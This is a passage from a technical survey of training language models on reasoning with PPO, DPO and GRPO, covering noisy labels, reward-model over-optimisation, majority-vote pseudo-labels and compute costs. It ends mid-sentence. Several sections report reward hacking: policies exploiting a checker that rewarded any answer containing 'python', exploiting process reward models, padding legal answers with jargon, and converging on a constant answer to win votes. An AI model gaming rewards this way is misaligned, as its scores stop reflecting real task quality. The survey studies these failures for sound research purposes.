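The untrained model scored 24.8%. The score after training fell 8.4 points as noise rose from 10% to 50%, a large drop for labels that should have no effect of their own. One possible reason is that half of each batch gave no training signal. The repair method replaces a label with the policy's most common answer if that answer is becoming more common and has stayed the same over time. It recovered almost all the loss, though the most common answer can be wrong.

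The worst results come from wrong acceptances that the policy can learn to trigger. In an arithmetic experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, a flawed checker rewarded any response containing the word "python". Accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. When the flawed checker gave the false reward only half the time, the policy didn't exploit it. The survey concludes that the average error rate matters less than whether the policy can find and repeat the error. This counts against learned reward models and judges, because their mistakes usually depend on wording and layout, which a policy can easily change.

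### Why random or wrong rewards sometimes help

In 2025, Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Incorrect answer labels also produced large gains. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, which came out after the model's training data had been collected.

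One explanation is that PPO-style clipping favours tokens that are already likely. A token with a probability of 0.9 can't reach the usual upper limit of 1.2 on the ratio of new to old probability, because its ratio can't exceed 1/0.9, or about 1.11. Random rewards push such a token up and down equally often, but clipping blocks some of the decreases and none of the increases, so its probability tends to rise. In Qwen2.5-Math, this may strengthen a useful habit of reasoning in code that the model already had. Other researchers have objected that this bias is too small to matter, and have found gains in some models outside the Qwen family.

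The model's training data may also have included the test questions. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. If so, random rewards might have helped the model reproduce memorised answers. On a test whose questions were not in the training data, only correct rewards gave stable gains.

Zhu and Kang found that at least 16.4% of the supposedly wrong labels in the original experiment were correct. When they removed these, training on the rest did no better than rewarding the model only for putting its answer in a box. Much of the apparent gain from wrong labels therefore probably came from better answer formatting. When they used random integers as labels, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model.

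These results show that a higher score on an old test is weak evidence that a reward model is any good, particularly with Qwen models, which 44 of the 46 training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used. The results don't mean that a developer can do without correct labels.

### Over-optimisation

Even if every label is correct, a reward model fitted to a small sample will score some other solutions wrongly. PPO searches for solutions with high scores, and the more it searches, the more overrated solutions it finds. The score keeps rising while the solutions' true quality levels off and then falls.

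Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement, fitted smaller reward models to its labels, and trained policies against the smaller ones. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) explains that the gap between the two models' scores measures the over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, the true reward followed the curve

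$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})}$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ depend on the reward model, and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty. If $\alpha$ is 1 and $\beta_{\text{RL}}$ is 0.5, the true reward peaks at a KL divergence of about 7.4 and is back to its starting level at about 55. More labels and larger reward models raised the peak. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Stronger starting models have since lowered this threshold, at least on easy pairs, since Razin and colleagues reached 97% accuracy on mathematics with 1,000.

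DPO also over-optimises, although it has no separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters to summarise text with DPO and two related methods. Quality rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the same kind of curve fitted the results. The fall often started before the first pass through the data ended. This is probably because training keeps widening the margin between preferred and rejected solutions, which moves probability to solutions that no one has judged.

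Even in mathematics, a policy can exploit the errors of a learned reward model. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.1% to 31.2% when a process reward model was used to score whole solutions. In another, researchers trained a policy against a process reward model and then rephrased its solutions. The rephrasing removed 43% of the gain in reward, so much of it had come from style.

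The decline can also start early. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions with GRPO. Between steps 15 and 45, the average reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. By the end of training, the answers had more citations and legal jargon.

### Defences against over-optimisation

Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty worked much like early stopping, since it didn't improve the true reward at a given KL divergence. It also doesn't show when quality starts to fall. In the legal experiment, the logged divergence was still below 0.01 when accuracy had dropped to 33%. Still, a developer whose reward model was fitted to a few hundred labels has more reason to keep the penalty than one who relies on a verifier.

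An ensemble is a group of reward models fitted to the same labels. PPO can use the lowest of their scores, so a solution earns a high reward only if every model gives it a high score. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that this greatly reduced over-optimisation even with 25% of labels flipped, and that adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation in their PPO runs. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic because all the reward models in an ensemble could share the same mistake, though they found that ensembles worked better when their members came from separately pretrained models. Models used as judges can also share mistakes, and a study in Gupta and Joshi's survey estimated that nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent ones.

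Early stopping needs some measure of true quality, and the best one is a held-out set of labels. If a developer sets aside 100 of 500 answer labels, a program can test every saved version of the policy against them. At 70% accuracy, the margin of error is about nine points either way, so the test can detect a collapse but not a small decline. Sampling several solutions to each problem reduces the error a little. Held-out preference pairs are less useful, because they measure how well the reward model ranks old solutions, while over-optimisation happens on new ones. To detect it, someone has to judge a sample of the policy's latest solutions, as in D2PO, which collects new labels during training.

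A reward model's accuracy before training is also a poor predictor of how fast the policy will improve. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that two reward models with the same accuracy can improve a policy at very different speeds. Training is slow when a reward model gives nearly the same score to everything the policy writes, even if it ranks those outputs correctly.

### Step labels as a remedy for lucky answers

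Step labels can distinguish a sound solution from one that reaches the right answer by luck, which an outcome reward can't do. OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* released 800,000 step labels as PRM800K. It generated 1,860 solutions to each test problem and used reward models to select one. The process reward model trained on the step labels chose a correct solution for 78.2% of problems, compared with 72.4% for a reward model trained on final answers. Gupta and Joshi cite an estimate that about 20% of the PRM800K labels are wrong.

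Like MM-PRM, Math-Shepherd (Wang et al., 2023) estimates each step's label by completing the solution from that step several times. In the simplest version, a step counts as good if any completion reaches the right answer. PPO with the resulting process reward model raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 77.9% to 84.1% on GSM8K and from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH. These gains are some of the best evidence that PPO with a learned reward can improve mathematical reasoning.

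These estimates depend on the difficulty of the problem as well as the quality of the step. Suppose a sound step in a hard problem leads to the right answer in 10% of completions. With eight completions, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail and the step counts as bad. If a wrong step also leads to the right answer in 10% of completions, because the model corrects the mistake or gets lucky, there is a 57% chance that at least one of the eight succeeds and the step counts as good. Running more completions wouldn't help distinguish the two steps, because both lead to the right answer at the same rate.

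Step-DPO (Lai and colleagues, 2024) applies step labels to DPO. Someone, or a strong model, finds the first wrong step in a solution. The policy then writes new continuations from the last correct step, and the developer keeps a correct replacement. The loss compares only the two versions of that step:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{step}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\Big(\beta \log \frac{\pi(s_c \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_c \mid x, s_{<k})} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(s_r \mid x, s_{<k})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(s_r \mid x, s_{<k})}\Big)\Big]$$

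Here $s_{<k}$ stands for the correct steps before the mistake, $s_c$ for the replacement step and $s_r$ for the wrong step. Ordinary DPO lowers the probability of everything in the rejected solution after it first differs from the preferred one, including later steps that follow correctly from the mistake. Step-DPO concentrates on the mistake. With about 10,000 pairs, it improved models of more than 70 billion parameters by nearly three points on MATH. The harm from a label that marks a correct step as the mistake is also concentrated, because it trains the policy to avoid that step.

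Process reward models have proved harder to use in reinforcement learning than these early results suggested. Gupta and Joshi report that a fixed process reward model becomes less accurate as the policy changes, and that policies have exploited several such models. One safer design uses the verifier's reward whenever at least one rollout is correct, and the process reward model's scores only when every rollout fails. This provides a signal on problems that would otherwise give none, without letting the learned scores override the verifier.

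## Using a few labels to grade many unlabelled problems

A developer who has 500 mathematics problems with known answers can often find tens of thousands more without answers. Training on those requires some estimate of which solutions are right. Both PPO and DPO can use such estimates:

| Source of the grades | Reward for PPO or GRPO | Pairs for DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model fitted to the labelled problems | Its score for each rollout | Highest-scoring solution against the lowest |
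| Majority vote among the policy's answers | 1 for a rollout that matches the vote, 0 otherwise | A matching solution against a non-matching one |
| True labels mixed with votes | The verifier's reward where an answer exists, the vote's elsewhere | Right-wrong pairs where an answer exists, vote pairs elsewhere |
| New labels on chosen solutions | Scores from a refitted reward model | The newly judged pairs |

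Most experiments with these methods use GRPO, some use DPO, and only a few use PPO itself.

### A reward model fitted to the labelled part

The developer trains a reward model on solutions graded against the known answers. The reward model then scores rollouts on the unlabelled problems, while the verifier still grades those on the labelled problems. Ivison and colleagues used unlabelled problems in a similar way to improve GSM8K accuracy, but they trained their reward model on tens of thousands of preference pairs.

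Shen, Tu and Wang tested the method with PPO in *Reinforcement Learning-based Semi-supervised Knowledge Distillation with LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026). Their policy was Galactica-125M, a very small model that solved GSM8K problems by writing Python programs. They had 7,356 labelled problems and about 385,000 unlabelled ones. Their 6.7-billion-parameter reward model had learned from graded GSM8K solutions. PPO reached 30.5% with a verifier on the labelled problems alone, 33.0% with the reward model on the unlabelled problems alone, and 39.3% with both.

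Part of this gain probably came from the reward model's size, which was more than 50 times the policy's. When the policy had 6.7 billion parameters, adding scores from Qwen3-8B, an ordinary language model with 8 billion parameters, raised accuracy only from 69.1% to 70.4%. Qwen3-8B was asked whether each solution was right, and the reward depended on the probability it assigned to "Yes" rather than "No".

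With the verifier, reward model and judge together, using all 385,000 unlabelled problems instead of 5% of them (about 19,000) raised the score only from 36.5% to 40.1%. A set of 9,233 problems from GSM-Plus gave 44.7%, but GSM-Plus consists of altered GSM8K test questions, so this figure partly reflects practice on near-copies of the test.

Shen and colleagues also used GRPO to train Qwen3-0.6B with only 919 labelled problems, taken from past AIME competitions, and about 14,000 unlabelled ones. A larger model judged its answers to the unlabelled problems. Average accuracy on the 2024, 2025 and 2026 competitions was 12.4% before training, 12.3% after training on the labelled problems alone, and 17.5% after training on both sets. The unlabelled problems clearly helped here, but the judge's ability came from its earlier training, not from the 919 labels.

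### Predicting rewards from similar problems

*MemReward* (Luo, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is a better test of what a reward model can learn from the labels themselves. The researchers trained two Qwen2.5 models with GRPO on mathematics, general questions and code, using true answers for 20% of the training problems. The table shows average scores on ten tests.

| Reward on the other 80% of problems | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
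|---|---|---|
| None (labelled problems only) | 62.7 | 75.7 |
| Ordinary reward classifier | 63.3 | 75.7 |
| Vote among the most similar labelled problems | 64.5 | 76.0 |
| MemReward | 68.1 | 77.0 |
| True answers for all problems | 70.5 | 79.1 |

The ordinary classifier, a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter model, added almost nothing. MemReward instead builds a graph that connects each labelled problem to similar problems and to the policy's solutions and answers. A graph neural network trained on the labelled part predicts whether a solution is right. During policy training, each new problem joins the graph next to its closest labelled neighbours, and a solution receives a reward of 1 if the network predicts that it is more likely right than wrong.

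With labels for a fifth of the problems, MemReward reached 96.6% of the fully labelled score for the smaller model and 97.3% for the larger one. These percentages overstate its contribution, because training on the labelled fifth alone reached 89.0% and 95.6%. MemReward closed 69% of the remaining gap for the smaller model and 39% for the larger one.

A robustness test also casts doubt on the source of the gain. Luo and colleagues randomly flipped the smaller model's predicted rewards. When each reward had a 50% chance of being flipped, the rewards carried no information, yet the average score fell by only 1.0 point and stayed more than four points above training on the labels alone. Random rewards can help Qwen models, and the labels-only run also used far fewer problems, so either could explain much of the gain. The predictions do matter somewhat, since flipping 70% of them lowered the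 score by ten points. MemReward also improved two Llama models by 2.6 and 3.0 points, and random rewards have done little for Llama models in other studies.

### A majority vote as a pseudo-label

Voting needs no labels. The policy solves a problem many times, and the most common final answer serves as a pseudo-label. Suppose a problem has only two plausible answers and the policy's solutions are independent. The chance that the vote picks the right answer then depends on how often a single solution is right:

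| Solutions that are right | 1 vote | 15 votes | 101 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 79% | 98% |
| 40% | 40% | 21% | 2% |

Voting turns a mediocre solver into a good grader in the top row, but in the bottom row most solutions share a misconception, so more votes make the wrong label almost certain. Voting works better when mistakes are scattered across different answers, because the right answer can then be the most common one with well under half the votes.

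Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, separate these two sources of error. If the share of right solutions differs from one half by at least $\gamma$, the chance that $m$ votes miss the policy's most common answer is at most

$$e^{-2m\gamma^2}$$

This bound shrinks quickly as $m$ grows, but it covers only sampling error. If the policy's most common answer is wrong, more votes can't correct it, and the error can't be detected from the votes alone.

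Training then reinforces the mistake. Suppose nine of 15 rollouts reach the same wrong answer and six are right. GRPO would give each wrong rollout an advantage of +0.82 and each right one −1.22. DPO could form 54 pairs from the same rollouts, all with a wrong solution labelled as better than a right one. After training, the wrong answer is likely to win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this loop and proposes breaking it by checking popular answers with external tools.

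### The vote as a reward

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the vote as a reward, a method called test-time reinforcement learning. The policy writes 64 solutions to each problem, the vote sets the pseudo-label, and GRPO trains the policy on 32 of the solutions. The policy trains on the test questions themselves, without the answers. The table shows accuracy before and after training.

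| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 46.7 → 83.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 55.8 → 83.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 48.6 → 63.7 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.8 → 0 | 40.8 → 51.0 |

On MATH-500 with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, PPO's accuracy followed GRPO's closely throughout training. The vote therefore seems to work as well for PPO as for GRPO, at least on problems of this difficulty.

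The policy can end up more accurate than its initial majority vote, because each update changes the next vote. On a set of American competition problems, a small Qwen model's final average accuracy was more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B did nearly as well when trained on votes as when trained on the true answers. But Qwen2.5-Math models also improve on MATH-500 when trained with random rewards, and they may have seen its questions before. The Llama and Mistral results are therefore better evidence of what voting adds.

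Voting helped even on AIME, where only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were right. Zuo and colleagues point out that 92% of the individual rewards were still correct. Suppose the right answer is 5, but two of ten rollouts give 7, one gives 5 and the other seven each give a different wrong answer. The vote picks 7 as the pseudo-label. The seven other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly get a reward of zero, and seven of the ten rewards are correct.

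This explanation is weaker than it looks, because in the example GRPO makes only the two rollouts that answered 7 more likely, and it makes the correct one less likely along with the rest. Learning on AIME must have come mainly from the problems where the vote was right. The scattered answers probably limited the damage on the other problems, because a wrong answer with few votes takes longer to become dominant.

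The benefit shrinks as problems get harder. When Zuo and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B separately on each difficulty level of MATH-500, accuracy rose by 45 points on the easiest problems and 17 on the hardest.

### The vote as a source of DPO pairs

*Self-Consistency Preference Optimization* (Prasad, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) builds DPO pairs from votes. Llama-3 8B wrote eight solutions to each problem. If the most common answer had at least half the votes, a solution with that answer was preferred to one with the least common answer. The loss adds Pang and colleagues' likelihood term to DPO and weights each pair by the difference in vote share, so a narrow win has less influence than a clear one. For example, if the preferred answer has six of eight votes and the rejected one has one, the weight is 5/8.

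After two rounds of sampling and training, accuracy was as follows:

| Source of the training signal | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 41.2 | 14.5 |
| Pairs ranked by an existing reward model | 50.1 | 18.1 |
| SFT on majority-vote solutions | 56.7 | 17.0 |
| Vote pairs | 63.9 | 19.7 |
| Pairs from true answers | 64.3 | 20.3 |
| True answers, plus votes on new problems | 66.6 | 20.5 |

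Pairs built by voting came within a point of pairs built from the true answers. They also beat pairs from a reward model trained on human step labels on MATH, probably in large part because voting produced fewer pairs in which the preferred solution was wrong and the rejected one right.

Prasad and colleagues still used about 800 problems with known answers to tune settings and choose the best saved version of each model. A developer with only a few hundred answers might reasonably use them the same way. Accuracy rose from 11.6% to 18.1% even on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles with no labelled problems for tuning.

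Requiring a larger share of votes for a pseudo-label gives better preference pairs but fewer of them. On MATH, a threshold of 10% gave 6,700 pairs, but the preferred solutions were right only 18 percentage points more often than the rejected ones. At 50%, there were 1,800 pairs, the gap was 57 points, and the model did best. At 70%, the pairs were better still, but only about 700 remained, and the model's accuracy was barely above the starting model's.

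A strict threshold leaves many hard problems without a pseudo-label. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) uses some of these problems by also labelling answers as wrong. If 16 solutions give ten different answers, an answer that appears only once is probably wrong, even if the right answer is unknown. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out a related problem with plain voting, which keeps the winning answer and discards the rest of the distribution, so 8 votes out of 15 produce the same label as 15 out of 15.

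Wang and colleagues tested a version of online DPO that updates more cautiously when a vote is close, by giving more weight to pairs that the policy already ranks the same way as the vote. Across five models and six tests, it matched or beat the best of three existing methods in 24 of 30 cases. With Qwen2.5-3B, it scored 73.3% on MATH-500, compared with 70.9% for TTRL. DPO therefore seems at least as good as reinforcement learning here, if it also trains on new solutions.

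### Extending the vote to code

*Preference Optimization for Reasoning with Pseudo Feedback* (Jiao, Guo and colleagues, 2024) uses majority voting to create test cases for programming problems, because programs have no single final answer to vote on. A language model writes inputs for a problem, the policy writes several programs, and the developer runs every program on every input. The most common output for each input becomes the expected output. The developer can then use these synthetic tests to grade new programs.

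With a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model, about 63% of the tests made this way were correct at first. If errors were independent, a correct program would pass ten out of ten such tests only about 1% of the time. Jiao and colleagues therefore treated a program as the preferred one in a pair if it passed enough tests and did clearly better than the other.

On APPS, DPO scored 17.4% with the made-up tests and 16.9% with the dataset's own tests, up from 15.4% before DPO. The made-up tests did better because there were more of them, about ten per problem compared with five real ones. When the researchers cut the made-up tests to five per problem, accuracy fell to 14.8%. Adding unlabelled problems from two other collections raised the score to 19.1%.

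The method also improved Mathstral-7B, a model from Mistral, on mathematics. DPO on pseudo-labels from GPT-4o, a much stronger model, raised its accuracy on MATH from 61.4% to 66.7%. Two more rounds, with pseudo-labels from votes among the model's own answers, raised it to 68.6%, and a third brought no further gain. Those rounds reused the same problems, whereas Llama-3.1-8B got new problems in each round and was still improving slowly after five. New unlabelled problems may therefore help more than repeated votes on old ones.

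### Mixing true labels with votes

Adding unlabelled problems graded by majority vote to a small labelled set doesn't always help. In *TRAPO*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on 1,000 labelled problems, and it averaged 39.4% on six mathematics tests. When they added 3,000 unlabelled problems with majority-vote rewards, the average was 39.2%. In their own method, TraPO (trajectory-based policy optimisation), they use the labelled problems to decide which votes to trust.

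TraPO records the policy's pass rate on each problem after every epoch. The pass rate is the share of rollouts with the right answer for a labelled problem, or the share that match the vote for an unlabelled one. TraPO then compares each unlabelled problem's sequence of pass rates with the average sequence for labelled problems, using cosine similarity, which measures how closely two sequences point in the same direction.

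Suppose the labelled average rises from 0.3 to 0.5 to 0.7. An unlabelled problem that goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 has a similarity of 0.997. One that stays at 0.9 throughout has a similarity of 0.95, and one that falls from 0.7 to 0.5 to 0.3 has 0.81. TraPO trains only on the unlabelled problems with the highest similarities, after an initial period on labelled problems alone.

| Training problems | Average on six mathematics tests |
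|---|---|
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 39.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 |

With 1,000 labels, TraPO gained 3.2 of the 3.7 points that labelling the other 3,000 problems would have added. This is the best evidence so far that unlabelled problems can substitute for labelled ones on mathematics. With 4,000 labels, it matched a run with 45,000 overall but, contrary to the paper's abstract, not on every test; it scored lower on AIME 2024 and AMC. Labels also had sharply diminishing returns in this experiment, as the first 4,000 were enough for 43.1% and the next 41,000 added only 2.4 points.

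One weakness of the selection rule is that a wrong answer also has a rising pass rate if it steadily gains votes. The rule still separated problems well, with accuracy more than 40 points higher on the tenth of unlabelled problems with the highest similarity than on the tenth with the lowest. Later mistakes could be harder to spot if most of the problems share one misconception.

### Why long self-training collapses

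A policy can maximise the vote reward without solving anything. If it answers "0" to every problem, all its rollouts agree and every one earns the full reward. Training can do harm without going that far, because each update makes the policy more consistent, which looks like progress whether or not the answers are right. Prasad and colleagues saw the winning answer's share of the votes grow with every round.

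Yang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed within tens of steps when trained only on unlabelled problems, while TraPO continued to improve. In the comparison by Wang and colleagues, three of 30 TTRL runs and two of 30 online DPO runs collapsed before the end, as did 11 runs of a method that rewards the policy's confidence. Both voting methods failed on AIME 2025 with two models that had solved less than 1% of its problems before training, because there were almost no correct answers for the vote to select. Wang and colleagues reported each run's final accuracy instead of its best, which matters because a developer without labels can't tell when to stop training.

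Learned graders can fail in the same way. On SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, Shen and colleagues trained two small models on unlabelled problems, using either the judge or the reward model to grade the answers. Three of the four runs collapsed, with accuracy falling despite high rewards. When they added 3,043 labelled problems, none collapsed.

True labels help because their reward doesn't depend on the policy agreeing with its own vote, but a small share of them doesn't remove the incentive to collapse. With 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled problems, a policy that always answers "0" gets a reward of 1 on each unlabelled problem and almost none on the labelled ones, for an average of about 0.75. A policy that solves 60% of problems and agrees with its own vote 70% of the time averages 0.675. The labels help by changing the path of training. The policy uses the same weights for both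 kinds of problem, so an update that rewards sound solutions on the labelled problems also affects how it answers the unlabelled ones.

Training must use the labels from the start. Once a policy gives the same wrong answer on every rollout of a labelled problem, GRPO's advantages for that problem are all zero, so the label can't correct the policy. TraPO lowers this risk by training only on labelled problems at first.

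Labels can still be too few or cover the wrong subject. When Yang and colleagues combined 1,000 labelled mathematics problems with 1,000 unlabelled problems from other subjects, ordinary voting lowered the mathematics average from 39.4% with the labelled problems alone to 35.2%, while TraPO raised it to 41.0%. Luo and colleagues also tried rewarding the solutions the policy was most confident about, alongside true answers for 20% of problems. The 3-billion-parameter model averaged 72.6, three points lower than when it was trained on the labelled problems alone.

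### Choosing what to label

A developer who can collect a few more labels can try to choose the most informative examples to label. D2PO does this by collecting preference labels for pairs of solutions that its reward model scores almost equally. Its results come from artificial tasks, and there is still little evidence that choosing examples this way reduces the number of labels needed for realistic reasoning problems.

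Many methods choose which problems to train on rather than grade unlabelled ones. Yu and colleagues list several, including LIMR, which keeps problems whose rewards rise in line with the average learning curve. Computing those rewards normally requires an answer label for every candidate, so LIMR saves training time but not labels. Another method, DOTS, measures difficulty on a small reference set and estimates it for other problems by similarity. This could in principle help choose which problems to label, since only the reference problems would need answers beforehand.

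The most promising problems to label are those where the rollouts' votes split closely between a few answers. If 16 rollouts split nine to seven between two answers, a label determines which group earns the reward, which gives GRPO a clear contrast between right and wrong. If all 16 agree, the label adds little to GRPO, because every rollout gets the same reward whether the answer is right or wrong. If the answers are scattered, the right one may not appear among them.

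But labelling only close votes would miss confident mistakes. The developer can estimate how common these are by labelling a random sample of the unanimous votes. If 90 of 100 sampled answers are right, the accuracy across all unanimous votes is probably between 84% and 96%, and the developer can judge whether to trust the rest. The ten mistakes may also help train a reward model, even where GRPO can't learn from them.

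### What one labelled example can and can't do

Yu and colleagues cite an experiment by Yiping Wang and colleagues (2025) in which training on one labelled problem did about as well as training on 7,500. If one label is enough, votes and reward models seem unnecessary.

One answer label can grade every rollout on that problem, so 500 updates with 64 rollouts each give 32,000 correct grades. As long as the policy solves the problem on some attempts and fails on others, GRPO can compare the two. This comparison can reinforce quite general habits, such as setting out each step, checking the arithmetic or finishing in the required format. The policy already has these habits from earlier training and only has to use them more often. This would also help explain why rough pseudo-labels can work so well on the same kinds of model.

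The experiment therefore depends on two advantages that a learned reward model lacks. The verifier grades only the one problem whose answer it has, so only the policy has to generalise, and the policy starts with most of the mathematics it needs.

A reward model fitted to one problem would have to grade problems it had never seen. Suppose the answer to the labelled problem is 12, and the developer fits a reward model to 1,000 graded solutions. The reward model can separate correct solutions from incorrect ones perfectly by checking whether they end in 12. On an unlabelled problem whose answer is 30, it would then give higher scores to solutions that end in 12, and PPO would train the policy to write them. Grading more solutions to the same problem wouldn't correct this. The labels have to come from enough different problems that correctness is the main thing the correct solutions have in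 common.

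## What each method costs in memory, computing time and labelling

PPO with a learned reward model needs about twice as much memory as offline DPO, and in one comparison on the same data it took about nine times as long. Most of the extra time is spent generating new solutions. Online DPO also generates new solutions, so it needs nearly as much computing as PPO. But when experts have to judge the solutions, paying them can easily cost more than all the computing.

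### Networks held in memory

PPO with a learned reward model keeps four networks in memory and trains two of them. Offline DPO keeps two and trains one.

The figures below assume a common setup in which each parameter being trained takes 16 bytes of GPU memory: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight, and 8 for the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps. A frozen parameter takes 2 bytes. A network with 7 billion parameters therefore takes 112 GB if it is being trained and 14 GB if it is frozen.

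| Method | Trained networks | Frozen networks | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with a learned reward model | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference policy | 252 GB |
| GRPO or online DPO with a learned reward model | Policy | Reward model, reference policy | 140 GB |
| Offline DPO | Policy | Reference policy | 126 GB |
| Offline DPO with stored reference probabilities | Policy | None | 112 GB |
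| GRPO with a verifier and no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |

The setup in the fourth row is possible because offline DPO's pairs never change. The developer can run the reference policy over them once, save its probabilities and unload it from memory.

These totals leave out the memory for activations, the intermediate results that training stores to compute gradients, and this memory grows with the length of the solutions. They also leave out the memory used by the software that generates the solutions, which usually holds its own 14 GB copy of the policy and a cache for each solution in progress.

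A larger reward model considerably increases the memory PPO needs. Ivison and colleagues got their best mathematics results from a 13-billion-parameter policy and a 70-billion-parameter reward model. By the same arithmetic, that combination takes 582 GB under PPO, while DPO on the same policy takes 234 GB. Training the reward model beforehand takes 1,120 GB. Shrinking the value model from 7 billion parameters to 1 billion reduces PPO's total in the table from 252 GB to 156 GB.

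Adapters nearly remove the difference in memory between PPO and DPO. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that the developer trains while the original network stays frozen. *GPO* (2025) used them for both methods on reasoning tasks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, adapters of the size used there would have roughly 20 million parameters and take 0.3 GB. If all four of PPO's networks share one frozen base and differ only in their adapters, PPO needs about 15 GB before activations and DPO about 14 GB. Adapters barely reduce sampling time, because the full network still has to produce every token.

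### Why sampling takes most of the time

Generating a solution takes much longer than training on it, because the policy generates tokens one at a time, while a GPU can train on all the tokens of a finished solution at once.

In Ivison and colleagues' runs on the UltraFeedback dataset, DPO took nine hours, while PPO took about three days, plus ten hours to fit the reward model. Rollouts accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. PPO generated one response of up to 1,024 tokens for each of 60,908 prompts, or at most 62 million tokens in total. DPO generated no responses. It was faster even though it went through its pairs three times and so trained on about 365,000 responses, six times as many as PPO.

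That is where the ratio of about nine comes from. The ratio in total chip time could be as high as 18, because some of the group's runs used 128 chips and others 256, and the paper gives the number of chips only for PPO.

Raheja and Pochhi put the resources needed for training at 4 to 8 times those of SFT for PPO and 1.5 times for DPO, which would mean PPO needs 2.7 to 5.3 times as many resources as DPO. They give no hardware, run lengths or source for these multiples, so the timings from Ivison and colleagues are better evidence, although they come from one model size and fairly short responses.

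Suppose a developer has 10,000 mathematics problems and samples four solutions to each from the policy. Offline DPO does this sampling once, while PPO repeats it on each of five passes.

| Tokens written | Offline DPO, ready-made pairs | Offline DPO, own samples | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 tokens per solution | 0 | 80 million | 400 million |
| 20,000 tokens per solution | 0 | 800 million | 4 billion |

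Online DPO on the same schedule as PPO also generates 400 million or 4 billion tokens. It saves some training time because it trains on only two of the solutions to each problem, as Lanchantin and colleagues point out.

### Timings on reasoning tasks

Newer software has reduced the share of time spent on sampling, at least for short solutions. *Localizing Credit at the Divergence* (2026) timed GRPO on an 8-billion-parameter model with eight H100 GPUs and a limit of 4,096 tokens. An average step took 11.2 seconds, of which 7.8 (70%) went on sampling solutions, 1.1 on scoring them and 2.3 on updating the policy. A whole run at this scale can take fairly little computing time. In *CERO* (2026), plain GRPO on a 4-billion-parameter model took 36.9 GPU-hours.

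Sampling again takes most of the computing when solutions are long. *Olmo 3* trained a 32-billion-parameter model with a GRPO-style method on solutions that averaged more than 10,000 tokens, using 160 GPUs to generate solutions and 64 to train on them. In a typical run, each step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training took 125. Lanchantin and colleagues, whose mathematics solutions were shorter, used 32 H200 GPUs for training and eight for sampling.

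*Olmo 3* also gives the best recent indication of how DPO and reinforcement learning compare on long reasoning. A search for the best DPO learning rate took about 18 hours on 64 GPUs per setting, so one DPO run took at most 1,152 GPU-hours. The developers later continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days on 224 GPUs, or about 113,000 GPU-hours. At the paper's price of $2 per H100-hour, the extension cost about $226,000 and a DPO run at most $2,300. The developers chose to run reinforcement learning for much longer, and other models had already written DPO's pairs, so the ratio of about 100 is not a fair comparison of the two methods. It does show how much a team can spend on sampling when longer training keeps helping.

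A learned reward model adds a smaller computing load. In *Range-GRPO* (2026), a baseline with a learned reward model used four GPUs for the policy and a fifth for the reward model. Preparing the reward model took 2.6 of the 19 hours.

### When a value model saves computing

PPO's value model takes memory and training time, but it can reduce the number of rollouts that training needs. Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, compared PPO with GRPO at several batch sizes. They describe each method by how closely its update points in the direction that would raise the true reward fastest. For a batch of $B$ rollouts, the expected cosine similarity between the two directions is approximately

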